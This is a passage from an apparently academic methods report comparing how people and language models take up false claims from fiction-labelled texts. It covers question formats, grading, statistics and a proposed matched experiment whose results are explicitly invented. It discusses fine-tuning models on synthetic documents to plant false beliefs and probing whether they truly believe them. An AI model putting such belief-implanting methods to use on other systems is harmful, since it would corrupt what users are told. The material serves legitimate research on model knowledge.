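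An estimate used to select the claims shouldn't also serve as the final value of n. A claim may attract few false answers in a small pilot by luck, and uptake will then seem to have risen when a second group takes the test. Measuring n again avoids this, with new participants in a human study or new wordings of the questions for a model.

Prior knowledge can also differ when values of n are equal, since people who don't write "Atlantic" may know the right answer or may just leave the question blank. The 2013 experiments with the light-bulb claim found about the same rise in both cases, but models may not show the same pattern, so it is safer to match the share of correct answers as well.

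### Delay and further training

People can forget where they read something before they forget what it said, so leakage may rise for a while after reading and then fall. In the invented example below, readers repeat a claim only if they remember it but have forgotten that it came from fiction.

| Time of test | Remember the claim | Of these, remember the source | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|
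| Same day | 80% | 80% | 16% |
| One week | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Three months | 10% | 10% | 9% |

Real readers don't follow this pattern exactly. In the 2003 story experiments, they sometimes repeated errors that they knew came from the stories. But the example shows why a single test soon after reading may not give a representative figure.

Research on repetition offers some indirect support. According to Ye and colleagues, the benefit of judging a statement's truth when first seeing it fades after about two days. The effect of repetition lasts longer, at 0.46 with no delay, 0.33 later the same day, 0.36 within a week and 0.25 after more than a week. These figures come from different studies and their intervals overlap, so they can't be read as a forgetting curve. If the protection a story's frame provides also fades faster than the claim itself, a quiz given minutes after the story underestimates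 eventual leakage.

A model's weights don't change while it sits unused, so a test a year later would give the same results apart from random variation in its word choices. The nearest equivalent to a delay is further training on other text, which can change what the model learned earlier.

The spaced runs by Sun and colleagues come close to imitating a delay. They presented the text once in every 20 batches of eight, so the model trained on 159 other examples for each presentation, and the pattern persisted even at one presentation in every 50 batches. But the text kept recurring, and to imitate a delay fully, an experimenter would have to stop presenting it, continue ordinary training and test the model at intervals. Penman reports that solutions respecting the frame are unstable, so a model might lose the frame before it loses the content, as people may forget the source first.

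Researchers could compare people and models when both can still report the same share of the planted claims, say 60%, because no number of documents naturally corresponds to a week's delay. If people leak more than the model at that point, the difference can't be due simply to how much each has retained.

### One reading in the prompt

In-context reading avoids the problem of dose, because the model can read the same story once, as a person does, and take the same quiz. The experimenter can also put the same puzzles between the story and the quiz, but puzzles that might make a person forget the story won't make the model forget it.

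If the story is still in the prompt, low leakage might only show that the model has access to the claim's source. High leakage would also be ambiguous, because the model might answer the quiz as if it were about the story. The instructions to both models and people should therefore say that the questions are about the real world.

The form of the prompt also matters. Slocum and colleagues tried three ways of planting a claim without training. The most effective was the best of 20 persuasive prompts written by another model. A set of 20 sample exchanges, eight of which supported the claim, came second, and pasting in the description of the false world worked worst. All three were meant to make the model accept the claim, whereas a sailing story mentions the ocean in passing, so none of them gives a rate that can be compared with the human one. Sun and colleagues also put their texts in the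 prompt and found a much weaker link between surprise and spillover than after training.

An experimenter could have the model write notes on the story, then delete the story and give the quiz with only the notes in the prompt. The model might note that the Atlantic is the largest ocean but omit that a fictional narrator said so. This would resemble a person remembering a claim but not its source, though the result would depend on what the model wrote down. A few training steps on the story itself would be closer to lasting memory, but the experimenter would have to choose a learning rate, which would affect how strongly the model learned the story.

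## Matching the questions and the unit of counting

Even if people and a model read the same text and start with the same knowledge, their leakage rates can differ because they take different tests. Participants in the story experiments usually answer each question once, in a few words, and may leave it blank. A model may have to answer open questions, choose between options, write software or defend its answer in an argument. Researchers may also collect hundreds of answers from it.

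### One state of knowledge, several rates

An invented example shows how much the question format alone can matter. Of 100 people who read that the Atlantic is the largest ocean, 20 now think so, 50 think it is the Pacific and 30 have no idea. Of 100 people who read the neutral version, 5 think it is the Atlantic, 55 think it is the Pacific and 40 have no idea. People with no idea leave an open question blank but pick at random on a multiple-choice question.

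| Test | f | n | Raw leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question, blanks counted | 20% | 5% | 15 points |
| Open question, blanks excluded | 28.6% | 8.3% | 20.2 points |
| Four options | 27.5% | 15% | 12.5 points |
| Two options, Atlantic or Pacific | 35% | 25% | 10 points |

The people are the same in every row, yet raw leakage is twice as high in the second row as in the last. When questions come with answer options, guessing raises the neutral rate more than the other rate, because more people in the neutral group have no answer in mind. Telling people not to guess could therefore also change the result.

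With a model, the rate also depends on how the experimenter draws the answers. Chatbots normally pick each word at random, weighted by its probability. A model that gives "Atlantic" a probability of 20% and "Pacific" 80% will produce "Atlantic" in about a fifth of its answers. If the experimenter always takes the most probable word instead, the model will never produce "Atlantic".

Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, tested how question format affects people's answers. Their online participants read 15 short messages about a warehouse fire. An early message implied that oil paint and gas cylinders carelessly stored in a closet were to blame, and a later one told some groups that the closet had been empty. The messages imitate a news report and contain an explicit correction, so the study provides little evidence of how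 much people take from fiction. But it does compare answer formats on the same material. Some participants typed at least 25 characters per answer, while others divided ten points among four possible explanations.

In the first pair of experiments, with 78 and 75 participants, the correction significantly reduced references to the paint and cylinders when people typed their answers, but not when they allocated points. In the second pair, with 157 and 166 participants, the results were reversed. This suggests that chance affected which result reached significance more than the format did, and Connor Desai and Reimers consider the overall pattern similar for both formats. However, allocating points probably takes more thought than choosing between two options, so the finding may not extend to simpler multiple-choice tests.

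Some of their participants were also unwilling to type. Of the 375 people who started the second pair, 323 finished. More than 4% of one group answered every closed question but left when they had to write something. If people who dislike typing also differ in how much they leak, an open quiz measures a selected group of people, much as a model's leakage rate covers a selected set of responses when researchers exclude refusals.

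Asking people what they remember can be just as unreliable. Only a little over half of the participants reported the correction when prompted, compared with 95% of people given a simple correction in an earlier laboratory study with the same story. Connor Desai and Reimers suspect many remembered it but didn't realize the question was about it. If so, an unclear memory question would make the memory-restricted version of leakage unreliable, because researchers would count remembered claims as forgotten.

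### The tests that models take

Slocum and colleagues gave their models a much wider range of tests. The examples here come from the claim that cakes bake at 450°F.

| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Open question | Answer a question about the claim in its own words |
| Two options | Choose between the true and the false answer |
| Comparison of worlds | Read descriptions of the true and false versions and decide which is likelier |
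| Practical task | Write code for a smart oven |
| Consequence | Describe temperature safety rules for a bakery kitchen |
| Estimate | Work out a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment |
| Critique | Find what is false in a text that assumes the claim |
| Debate | Defend its answer over four turns against another model |

Only the open question and the choice between two options closely resemble the tests in the story experiments. A model can do well on one test and badly on another, as the model trained on the inverse cube law did, so a single "belief rate" depends on which tests the researchers include. But the rates stayed the same when Slocum and colleagues translated their open questions into Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the training documents were in English.

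The simplest way to match the tests is to give the model the human quiz, with the same wording and the same option of leaving a question blank. People could also take some of the model's tests. For example, an experimenter might ask readers of the sailing story to sketch a route across the world's largest ocean, without telling them which ocean that is. A line from Portugal to Florida would show that the error had spread beyond the quiz question.

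### Does an answer show belief?

Slocum and colleagues wanted to know whether their fine-tuned models believed the planted claims or were only playing along. As a control, they gave a model without fine-tuning the description of the false world in its prompt and told it to pretend that the description was true. Unlike the conversations they used to contain claims during training, this control never changes the weights, and the instruction is still in the prompt during the test.

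The pretending model scored well on the open questions and the two-option questions, but poorly when the prompt also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. That instruction barely affected the fine-tuned models. Slocum and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models were not simply pretending.

The control also shows a weakness in the direct questions. A model told to pretend that a claim is true can score high on them without believing it, so a high score, even 100%, can't show that another model believes the claim. Nobody told the fine-tuned models to pretend, but models readily take on roles, and training on thousands of documents about an odd claim might teach one to play along anyway.

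Scrutiny is a better test, but it isn't conclusive. Slocum and colleagues' wording tells the model to answer according to what it "actually believes". This conflicts with an instruction to pretend, so a pretending model's score may fall just because it follows the scrutiny instruction instead. The fine-tuned model has no instruction to pretend, so it doesn't face this conflict. A model told more forcefully to pretend might also keep pretending under scrutiny, so this test could produce false positives too.

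A claim could also survive scrutiny because the model is bad at scrutinising. In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues had a version of Qwen3 with 32 billion weights reason for longer before answering, up to about 1,200 tokens, and told it to look for contradictions with other facts. The extra reasoning made almost no difference, and the model changed its position partway through in at most about 10% of cases. Slocum and colleagues note that training may not have taught models to use such reasoning to question what they already believe.

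They also used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether it represents a statement as true. Probes trained on unrelated true and false statements classified most planted claims as true, but they did the same for claims the model had seen only in a persuasive prompt, and the model often abandoned those claims when challenged. A stricter probe, trained partly on other planted claims, could distinguish most planted falsehoods from true statements, except for the most plausible ones. Even when it did, the model might have represented a planted claim differently because of some quirk in the documents, not because it disbelieved the claim. The story experiments have no equivalent measure, so the probe results can't be used to compare people and models directly.

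The human quiz also can't distinguish leakage from pretending. Someone told to answer as if the sailing story were accurate would write "Atlantic", and the experimenter would count it as leakage. Participants may also pretend without being told to. Rapp and colleagues asked which statements hold "in everyday life", which makes this less likely but can't rule it out.

Some evidence also suggests that people can repeat a claim without having accepted it. In their second pair of experiments, Connor Desai and Reimers included a group that read about the paint and cylinders only in the message saying that the closet had been empty. These participants blamed the paint and cylinders about as often as people who had first read the claim and then its correction. The researchers suggest that people search their memory for possible causes and recall the cylinders but not the correction. Such an answer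 shows what came to mind, which may be quite different from what the person would say after a moment's thought.

An experimenter could run the pretending control on people. One group would read the story and answer normally, and another would answer as if everything in it were true. The experimenter would then tell both groups that the story contained errors and ask them to answer again with what they really think. If the ordinary readers kept the story's answers much more often than the pretenders did, that would be evidence of belief. Paying participants for correct answers could also discourage them from playing along.

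Without such controls, comparing people's quiz answers with a model's answers to direct questions can still measure leakage, which concerns false answers. The comparison doesn't support the claim that people believe more of what they read than the model does, or the reverse.

### How grading moves the rate

Open-ended answers need a grader, and the grader's instructions can change the rate as much as the question does. Slocum and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet judge whether each answer fitted the true or the false version of the world, and they discarded ambiguous answers. But the instructions for grading answers that don't mention the false claim vary between tests. If an answer about kitchen safety never mentions the claim, the judge should usually count it as agreeing with the truth. An estimate that mentions no details from either version counts as ambiguous and is discarded.

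Suppose that 30 of 100 answers state the false claim, 10 state the true one and 60 mention neither. Under the rule for consequences, uptake is 30 out of 100, or 30%. Under the rule for estimates, it is 30 out of 40, or 75%. Both rules are defensible, since an answer that mentions neither claim is weak evidence either way, but the two rates are not comparable.

Graders also have to decide whether to count answers that assume a claim without stating it. Penman counts these as uptake. GPT-5.5 judged the Sheeran and dentist tests using separate criteria for each question, because a general instruction could miss indirect cases, such as an answer that lists Sheeran among the medallists without saying that he won. Connor Desai and Reimers graded their participants more strictly. An answer saying that the fire spread because the shop contained many flammable things scored zero, since it didn't specifically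 mention paint, gas or anything else from the false claim. Grading the model leniently and people strictly would produce a gap between their scores even if their answers were identical.

Penman used the original Qwen3-8B as the judge for the Novelists and Mixed tests. A judge closely related to the tested models might share some of their weaknesses. For example, it might fail to flag a fluent biography that treats an invented writer as real. Penman and another model spot-checked the judge's output, but the paper gives no error rate.

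The effect of such errors depends on the measure. Let p be the true uptake rate, s the share of cases of uptake that the judge catches, and e the share of other answers that it wrongly counts as uptake. The observed rate is then

observed rate = s × p + e × (1 − p) = e + (s − e) × p

When we subtract the neutral rate from the framed rate, the first e cancels out:

observed raw leakage = (s − e) × true raw leakage

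A judge with s = 90% and e = 10% would measure a true leakage of 60 points as 48. In relative leakage, the factor s − e appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels out too. An imperfect judge therefore leaves relative leakage unchanged if its errors are equally common in all three conditions. They might not be, since a model trained on notices may give more hedged answers, which are harder to grade.

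Human coders also make errors. In the first experiment by Connor Desai and Reimers, two coders independently marked every typed answer and agreed on 88% of them. In a comparison of people and models, the same graders should mark both sets of answers in random order, without knowing which came from a person. Hiding the source only works if the model has to keep its answers as short as people's, because graders could tell that a model wrote a long, polished reply.

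### Answers, runs and claims

A leakage rate of 20% can describe different situations. In a study of people, it may mean that one person in five gives the false answer and the others never would. In a study of a language model, it may mean that one trained model gives the false answer a fifth of the time. Collecting more answers from that model doesn't show what would happen if the researchers trained it again.

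In an invented experiment, researchers train one model on marked documents about one claim and collect 100 answers to each of ten questions. Of the 1,000 answers, 700 agree with the claim. If the answers were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 1.4 points

and the 95% interval would run from about 67% to 73%.

The researchers then repeat the training four times, with the documents in a different order each time. The five runs give rates of 70%, 45%, 82%, 58% and 75%, with an average of 66% and a standard deviation of 14.6 points. With the run as the unit, the standard error is 14.6 / √5, or 6.5 points. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, so the 95% interval uses a multiplier of 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 and extends from about 48% to 84%. The first interval was far too narrow, but the researchers could not have discovered this from the 1,000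 answers, which contained no information about differences between runs.

The choice of claim adds another source of variation. If C is the number of claims, R the number of runs per claim and K the number of answers per run, the variance of the average rate is approximately

Var ≈ σ²(claims) / C + σ²(runs) / (C × R) + σ²(answers) / (C × R × K)

Here σ is the standard deviation at each level. The table uses 20 percentage points for claims, 15 for runs and 46 for single answers (about the value for a rate of 70%). It leaves out differences between questions about the same claim. Every design has 1,000 answers.

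| Claims | Runs per claim | Answers per run | Standard error for claims of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 25 points |
| 1 | 20 | 50 | 20 points |
| 20 | 1 | 50 | 6 points |

More runs help a lot if the researchers only want to know about one claim. The first term then disappears, and 20 runs reduce the standard error from 15 points to less than 4. But learning how models handle marked falsehoods in general requires many claims, and more runs of each claim help little.

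Penman's results suggest that differences between runs are a concern. In the Sheeran and dentist tests, each run's score averages five questions at each of the last 13 snapshots of the model, or 65 answers. If those answers were independent, a rate of 30% from a single run would have a margin of about 11 points. The margin for the dentist after plain documents was 20 points, even with several runs. Part of that width may reflect how few runs there were. The Novelists and Mixed tests are better designed for general conclusions because they cover many subjects, each with its own training run.

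Slocum and colleagues' error bars show the standard deviation across claims, which measures how much the claims differ, not how precisely the experiment estimated their average. Three of their four groups contain only five claims. With five claims, a standard deviation of 20 points would mean a 95% margin of error of about 25 points on either side of the average.

Human studies have the same problem with items. Testing more people doesn't make up for having few planted errors. If the stories contain eight errors and uptake varies between them with a standard deviation of 20 points, the errors alone contribute a standard error of 7 points, even with 10,000 readers. An analysis should therefore treat both people and errors as samples from larger groups.

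Training runs are not equivalent to people as units of counting, because all runs from one base model start with the same weights, while people bring different knowledge and reading habits to a story. A hundred runs of Qwen3-8B are more like one person reading the story afresh a hundred times than like a hundred people. To generalize across models, researchers also have to vary the base model.

### Reporting the human side

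Many AI evaluations have no human baseline. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found one in 146 papers and none in 305. A baseline also needs to include details of who took the test and under what conditions.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, recommends that reports with a human baseline give the number of participants, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them. Reports should also describe the testing conditions, including what resources people could use, and any differences between the human test and the model's. If there is no human baseline, the report should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found that they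 included many of the recommended details inconsistently and that a few appeared in none of them.

Most of these requirements carry over to leakage. "Qualifications" would mainly mean age, education and what the participants already knew about the planted claims. Researchers would also need to report whether participants could leave answers blank, whether the instructions discouraged guessing, and how much time passed between the reading and the quiz.

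*STREAM (ChemBio)* also asks for a justification if the human summary figure is neither an average nor the same measure as the model's. This matters for the prompting experiments by Slocum and colleagues, who reported results for the best of 20 persuasive prompts. A matching human study would need 20 versions of the story, with results reported only for the most misleading one. Reporting the model's average over all 20 prompts would be simpler.

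## A matched experiment for people and models

This experiment is a proposal that nobody has run, and all its results are invented. It would give people and a language model the same stories and quiz, with neutral, fiction-framed and asserted versions of every claim.

### One story in three versions

Each story is about 140 words long and contains one claim. In this example, a woman tells a neighbor about a business trip to Oslo, which she calls the capital of Finland. (The capital is Helsinki.)

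| Version | Label before and after the story | What the woman mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Either of the two labels below | A trip to the capital of Finland |
| Fiction-framed | "This is a short story. Its characters, its events and some of its facts are invented." | A trip to Oslo, the capital of Finland |
| Asserted | "This is a true account. An editor has checked its facts." | A trip to Oslo, the capital of Finland |

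The last two versions use identical text, so only the label can cause a difference between f and a. The fiction label mentions invented facts because a plain "short story" label would give readers no reason to doubt the geography. Each label appears on half of the neutral stories, so that n does not depend on either one.

The main set has 36 stories, 18 with false claims and 18 with true ones. The experimenter splits them into three groups of 12, each half false and half true, and rotates the versions:

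| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation A | Neutral | Fiction-framed | Asserted |
| Rotation B | Fiction-framed | Asserted | Neutral |
| Rotation C | Asserted | Neutral | Fiction-framed |

A third of the people and a third of the training runs follow each rotation. Each person or run gets only one version of each claim, and every claim appears equally often in all three versions. Training on this many claims in one run is feasible, since Slocum and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights on 20 false and 20 true facts at once.

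Rotation also means that n comes from the trained model instead of the original one. Kirchenbauer and colleagues show how much this matters. They trained a model on documents about two thirds of their invented events, then asked it multiple-choice questions about all of them. Accuracy rose 13.4 points (from 31.9% to 45.3%) for the events in the documents and 12.9 points (from 30.5% to 43.4%) for the events left out. Because the model improved almost as much on events it had never read about, only about half a point of the 13.4-point gain over the original model can be attributed to the facts themselves.

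A drawback of the rotation is that each run mixes stories labeled as fiction with stories labeled as fact, whereas earlier experiments put a notice on every synthetic document. A few extra runs with every story labeled as fiction would show whether the mixture changes the result.

The true facts check for blanket distrust, because a reader who rejects everything labeled as fiction will have low leakage but will also learn none of the true facts. These facts should be obscure, so that people and the model are unlikely to know them already.

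### Choosing the claims

In a pretest, about 100 people answer the quiz questions without reading any stories, and the original model answers each question 100 times. The experimenter keeps a false claim if the planted answer makes up 2% to 10% of answers in both groups and the two groups have similar shares of correct answers. The Oslo claim would probably fail this test, because a model that knows Finland's capital will almost never answer "Oslo". Most usable claims will be more obscure.

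In a pretest of this size, a question to which only 1% of people would give the planted answer still has about a one in four chance of reaching the 2% minimum. The neutral condition therefore measures n again.

Invented people, places and products form a separate set with its own participants and training runs. They need a different quiz, because a reader who is asked where a story's imaginary lake is can answer from the story while knowing that the lake doesn't exist. The quiz therefore asks whether the lake is real, with "don't know" as an option, and mixes in real lakes that few people have heard of. Uptake is the share of answers that call the invented lake real.

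### What existing materials can supply

In 2004, Marsh published a set of stories for experiments of this kind that include both well-known and obscure facts. The facts suit an open quiz because each has a short answer. But the nine stories are five to seven pages each, which is a lot to read in one online session.

Salovich, Imundo and Rapp (2022), in *Story stimuli for instantiating true and false beliefs about the world*, offer a more convenient format. They wrote 39 conversations of 125 to 150 words, each in an accurate and an inaccurate version, and followed each with a comprehension question about something other than the claim. They also measured how many people already knew the right answer, which in a general online sample ranged from 32% for the relationship between sugar and hyperactivity in children to 91% for the effect of brushing on gums. The figures were similar in a sample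 matched to the US population (r = 0.90), so experimenters could use them as a first filter.

Salovich and colleagues found clear leakage in all three of their experiments. People judged 50%, 38% and 44% of statements wrongly after reading inaccurate stories, compared with 34%, 29% and 38% on topics they had not read about. Raw leakage was 16, 9 and 6 points. But the conversations have no neutral version, and they make general claims, such as the claim that brushing your teeth can lead to gum disease. Such claims work better as true-or-false statements than as open questions. The proposed experiment keeps the short format but uses facts like those in the 2004 stories.

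The invented set could come from *FictionalQA*, which has 100 events, 1,500 documents and 3,036 usable questions. The documents would need labels and neutral versions. The multiple-choice questions are less useful because the stray answer "Western and Eastern" is an option in almost a third of them. The model had at first chosen that option in more than a quarter of the questions it learned to answer, so some of its progress came from no longer picking an absurd answer.

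### Readers and training runs

| Group | Exposure to each story | Time of test | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | One reading | Same day | 150 people |
| People | One reading | After a week | 150 people |
| People | Three readings on consecutive days | Same day as the last reading | 150 people |
| People | Three readings on consecutive days | A week after the last reading | 150 people |
| Model, stories in the prompt | One reading | At once | 150 prompts |
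| Fine-tuned model | 30 retellings | After training | 15 runs |
| Fine-tuned model | 300 retellings | After training | 15 runs |
| Fine-tuned model | 3,000 retellings | After training | 15 runs |
| Fine-tuned model, ordinary text only | None | After training | 3 runs |

One session should take people 35 to 40 minutes, judging by the experiments of Salovich and colleagues, where participants took roughly 25 minutes to read 26 stories and make 39 judgments. They excluded people who got fewer than 70% of the comprehension questions right or admitted to looking up answers, which left 42 of 50 participants in one experiment and 133 of 150 in another. Recruiting about 180 people per group should therefore leave 150, although the groups with several sessions will lose more.

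Each person takes the quiz only once, because answering on the first day could change the answers a week later. People in the delayed groups may believe the false claims for a week, so none of the claims should be about health. At the end, the experimenter tells all participants which claims were false.

For fine-tuning, another language model retells each story in different words. It writes each retelling once, and the experimenter then attaches one label or the other, so the framed and asserted versions differ only in their label. The retellings should state the claim plainly and agree with one another. When Slocum and colleagues revised a set of poor documents, making them more consistent and stating the claim more directly raised uptake substantially, while realism mattered much less.

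The experimenter mixes the retellings with an equal amount of ordinary text. At the highest dose, the 36 stories together come to about 20 million tokens, as much as Slocum and colleagues used for one claim. The experimenter may therefore have to raise the learning rate in pilot runs until asserted claims have a clear effect, and keep that rate for all later runs. The five runs for each rotation and dose differ in the order of the texts. The runs on ordinary text alone show how much the training procedure itself changes the answers. All the runs start from the same base model.

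People and models take the same open quiz. Its questions are about the real world, and any of them can be left blank. No question may refer to "the story" or "the passage". Penman checked the questions for such phrases because they turn a test of what the model has learned into a test of reading comprehension. Each fine-tuned model takes the quiz ten times, with the questions in a different order each time. A second questionnaire then covers which claims the stories mentioned and under which label.

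### The statistical model

A logistic regression predicts the log-odds that an answer agrees with the planted claim:

logit(p) = b₀ + b₁M + b₂N + b₃F + b₄(M × N) + b₅(M × F) + claim + reader

M is 1 for the language model and 0 for people. N is 1 in the neutral condition and F is 1 in the fiction-framed condition, so the asserted condition is the baseline. The last two terms adjust for each claim and for each person or training run.

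The coefficient b₃ is the effect on people of the fiction label compared with the fact label, and should be negative. For the language model, the effect is b₃ + b₅. The experiment is designed to estimate the difference between these effects, the interaction b₅. If b₅ is positive, the fiction label reduces uptake less in the model than in people.

Salovich and colleagues used a similar regression, with one adjustment for each person and one for each story. The proposed analysis should also let the label's effect vary from claim to claim, separately for people and the model. Otherwise its margin of error would apply only to these 18 false claims. A separate regression for the true facts uses correct answers as the outcome.

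The coefficients won't exactly match log-odds computed from the average percentages. In the first experiment by Salovich and colleagues, the error rate rose from 34% to 50%, a difference of 0.66 in log-odds, but the coefficient in their regression was 0.78. Averaging over people and stories with different error rates shrinks the difference. If people vary more than training runs do, averaging will shrink the human effects more, so the final test should rely on the regression.

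### Deciding beforehand what would count

The main comparison pairs people who read the stories once and took the quiz the same day with the fine-tuned model at the dose where its a − n is closest to theirs. The experimenter picks this dose in pilot runs that contain only neutral and asserted stories, so the choice can't depend on how well the fiction label works.

The rules below apply to the claim that models ignore frames more than people do. The experimenter checks for floor and ceiling effects before looking at b₅.

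| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| a − n is below 10 points in either group | Uninformative, because of a floor |
| f and a are both above 90% in either group | Uninformative, because of a ceiling |
| The 95% interval for b₅ lies above 0 and extends past 0.3 | Supports the claim |
| The interval lies between −0.3 and 0.3 | Counts against the claim, because the difference is small at most |
| The interval lies below 0 and extends past −0.3 | Counts against the claim, because the label works better in the model |
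| Any other interval | Undecided |

Raw leakage doesn't appear among these rules, because it also depends on how readily each group takes up asserted claims.

Penman's test with invented novelists illustrates a ceiling effect. Resistance was only 1%, so uptake was 99% if all the other answers agreed with the claims. A notice that halved the odds of a false answer would then have lowered uptake only to 98%, a change no larger than the test's margin of error.

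### The invented results

The table covers the false claims. Each rate is based on 900 answers, either from 150 people or prompts with six claims each, or from 15 runs with six claims and ten quizzes each. The last column is logit(f) − logit(a), the effect of the fiction label compared with the fact label.

| Invented data | n | f | a | Raw leakage | Relative leakage | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
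| People, one reading, same day | 5% | 15% | 25% | 10 points | 0.50 | −0.64 |
| People, one reading, a week later | 5% | 13% | 16% | 8 points | 0.73 | −0.24 |
| People, three readings, same day | 5% | 21% | 34% | 16 points | 0.55 | −0.66 |
| People, three readings, a week later | 5% | 20% | 25% | 15 points | 0.75 | −0.29 |
| Model, stories in the prompt | 4% | 5% | 24% | 1 point | 0.05 | −1.79 |
| Model, 30 retellings | 5% | 6% | 7% | 1 point | 0.50 | −0.16 |
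| Model, 300 retellings | 6% | 25% | 26% | 19 points | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| Model, 3,000 retellings | 8% | 96% | 97% | 88 points | 0.99 | −0.30 |

Raw leakage alone could support opposite conclusions about whether people or models leak more, depending on how the model is given the stories. After 3,000 retellings, the model leaks nearly nine times as much as people who read the stories once. With the stories in its prompt, it leaks a tenth as much as those people.

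The right dose for the main comparison is 300 retellings, where a − n is 20 points, as it is for people. Relative leakage is 0.95 for the model and 0.50 for people. Ignoring the shrinkage from averaging, the interaction is

b₅ = −0.053 − (−0.636) ≈ 0.58

The fiction label lowers the odds of a false answer by 47% in people and by 5% in the model.

The uncertainty in b₅ has three sources. The people's answers contribute a variance of about 0.0146. The model's answers would contribute 0.0117 if they were independent, but ten answers by one trained model to the same question tend to be alike. If their correlation is 0.2, this figure rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, to 0.0328. Finally, the gap between people and the model will differ from claim to claim. With a standard deviation of 0.5 across 18 claims, this adds 0.25 / 18 = 0.0139. So

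SE(b₅) ≈ √(0.0146 + 0.0328 + 0.0139) ≈ 0.25

and the 95% interval runs from about 0.10 to 1.07. Under the rules, this supports the claim, though the difference could be anything from slight to very large. Doubling the number of training runs would reduce the standard error to 0.21. Collecting ten times as many answers from the same runs would only reduce it to 0.23.

With this standard error, the experiment could not have shown that people and the model are about equal. Even an estimate of zero would have had an interval of roughly −0.49 to 0.49, far wider than the rule allows. Tripling the number of claims would narrow the interval to about ±0.28 if every person and every run saw all of them, but people would then need several sessions.

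We can learn very little from the lowest and highest doses. After 30 retellings, the model's relative leakage is 0.50, the same as for people, but this is one point divided by two, with a margin of error of about ±1.6. After 3,000 retellings, the label still lowers the odds of a false answer by about a quarter, even though a relative leakage of 0.99 makes it look as if the label has no effect. The margin of error for b₅ is about ±0.9.

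When the stories are in the prompt, b₅ is about −1.16, so the label works much better in the model than in people. This counts against the claim for in-context reading, but it doesn't overturn the fine-tuning result, because here the labels are still in the prompt when the model answers.

The delayed groups show why the experimenter has to name the main comparison in advance. People who read the stories three times and waited a week also have an a − n of 20 points. Compared with them, the model's b₅ is 0.24, with an interval from about −0.24 to 0.71, so the verdict is undecided. The invented readers lost much of the label's protection within a week. To make this comparison fair, the experimenter would first train the model further on ordinary text.

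The true facts help explain why the label worked in people. Suppose that correct answers on these facts rise from 20% in the neutral condition to 38% under the fiction label and 44% under the fact label. People then learn 75% as much under the fiction label as under the fact label (18 points compared with 24), whereas the figure for false claims is 50%. This suggests that the fiction label prompted people to check claims against what they knew. If the figure for true facts had also been 50%, the label would simply have made them distrust everything in the story.

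## What rate of leakage would count as unusual

Calling a rate of leakage unusual requires a reference, which could be the human average, the spread among people, an ideal reader, or the same model under other conditions. The choice matters because a model could leak more than the average person but less than many individual people. It could also match people exactly and still be making a mistake, if people make that mistake too.

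### Four references

The human average is the mean leakage of people who read the same claims under the same frame. It depends partly on which claims the researchers keep. Rapp and colleagues first asked 28 students to pick the accurate version of each of 16 assertions, and the share who did so ranged from 21% to 100%. They replaced the three assertions that fell below 65%. Keeping those would have raised the neutral error rate, leaving less room for the story to increase it.

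An average also doesn't show how much people differ. Suppose that people repeat 40% of a story's errors on average, and that their true rates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points. In a study of 400 readers with eight errors each, the standard error of the average would be only about 1 point, so a model that repeats 45% would be clearly above the average. Yet about 37% of people would have a higher rate than the model. Ye and colleagues' interval for the effect of repetition, 0.30 to 0.44, also describes only the average effect, and the effect varied substantially within and between studies.

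It is easy to overestimate how much people differ. With eight errors per person, chance alone adds about 16 points of variation, which raises the standard deviation of the scores to about 22 points. The 95th percentile would then seem to be 77% when it is really about 65%, and a model that repeats 70% of the errors would wrongly look normal.

Appel and Maleckar's "fake" label gives the best hint of how much relative leakage varies between people. Among readers who enjoy effortful thinking, the label lowered belief by almost 0.9 points, about as much as the non-fiction version had raised it in the average reader. If the unlabelled story would have moved these readers as much as anyone else, their relative leakage was close to 0. Among readers who don't enjoy such thinking, the label made no reliable difference, so their relative leakage was close to 1. People's relative leakage under a falsity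 label may therefore span most of the range from 0 to 1.

An ideal reader starts with the same knowledge as a real reader and draws exactly the conclusions the evidence supports. This reader is a standard of correctness, so a leakage rate that is normal among people can still fail to meet it.

Comparing uptake after marked documents with the same model's uptake after plain documents shows how much the notice prevented, which is what relative leakage measures. The model's answers with the marked document in its prompt show whether it can use the notice at all. This second test should use the original model, because training can change how a model judges the documents. Slocum and colleagues found that trained models rated documents about their planted claim as more realistic than the original model did, and sometimes as more realistic than ordinary web text.

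### What an ideal reader would learn

Bayes' rule says how far a piece of evidence should move someone's belief. In terms of odds, it is

odds after reading = odds before reading × L

where L is the probability of finding this statement in the text if the claim is true, divided by the probability of finding it there if the claim is false.

Suppose a detective in a realistic novel mentions in passing which of a remote province's ten cities is the capital. The reader has never heard of the province and considers all ten equally likely, so the odds for the named city start at 1 to 9. Suppose also that novelists get 90% of such details right and spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong answers. Then

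L = 0.90 / (0.10 / 9) = 81

and the odds after reading are 9 to 1, or 90%. The table repeats the calculation for other texts. All the accuracy figures are invented, and the last column treats the reference book as the asserted condition.

| What the reader finds | L | Probability that the claim is true | Relative leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 10% | – |
| A reference book that gets 99% of such details right | 891 | 99% | 1 |
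| A realistic novel that gets 90% right | 81 | 90% | 0.90 |
| A novel with a warning that half of such details are wrong | 9 | 50% | 0.45 |
| A text with a notice, of a kind that is right 99% of the time, that this claim is false | 1/11 | 1% | −0.10 |

An ideal reader should learn nearly as much about an unfamiliar province from a realistic novel as from a reference book. If the author was wrong, the reader will come away with a false belief but will not have reasoned badly. After the falsity notice, the reader should believe the claim slightly less than someone who never saw the text.

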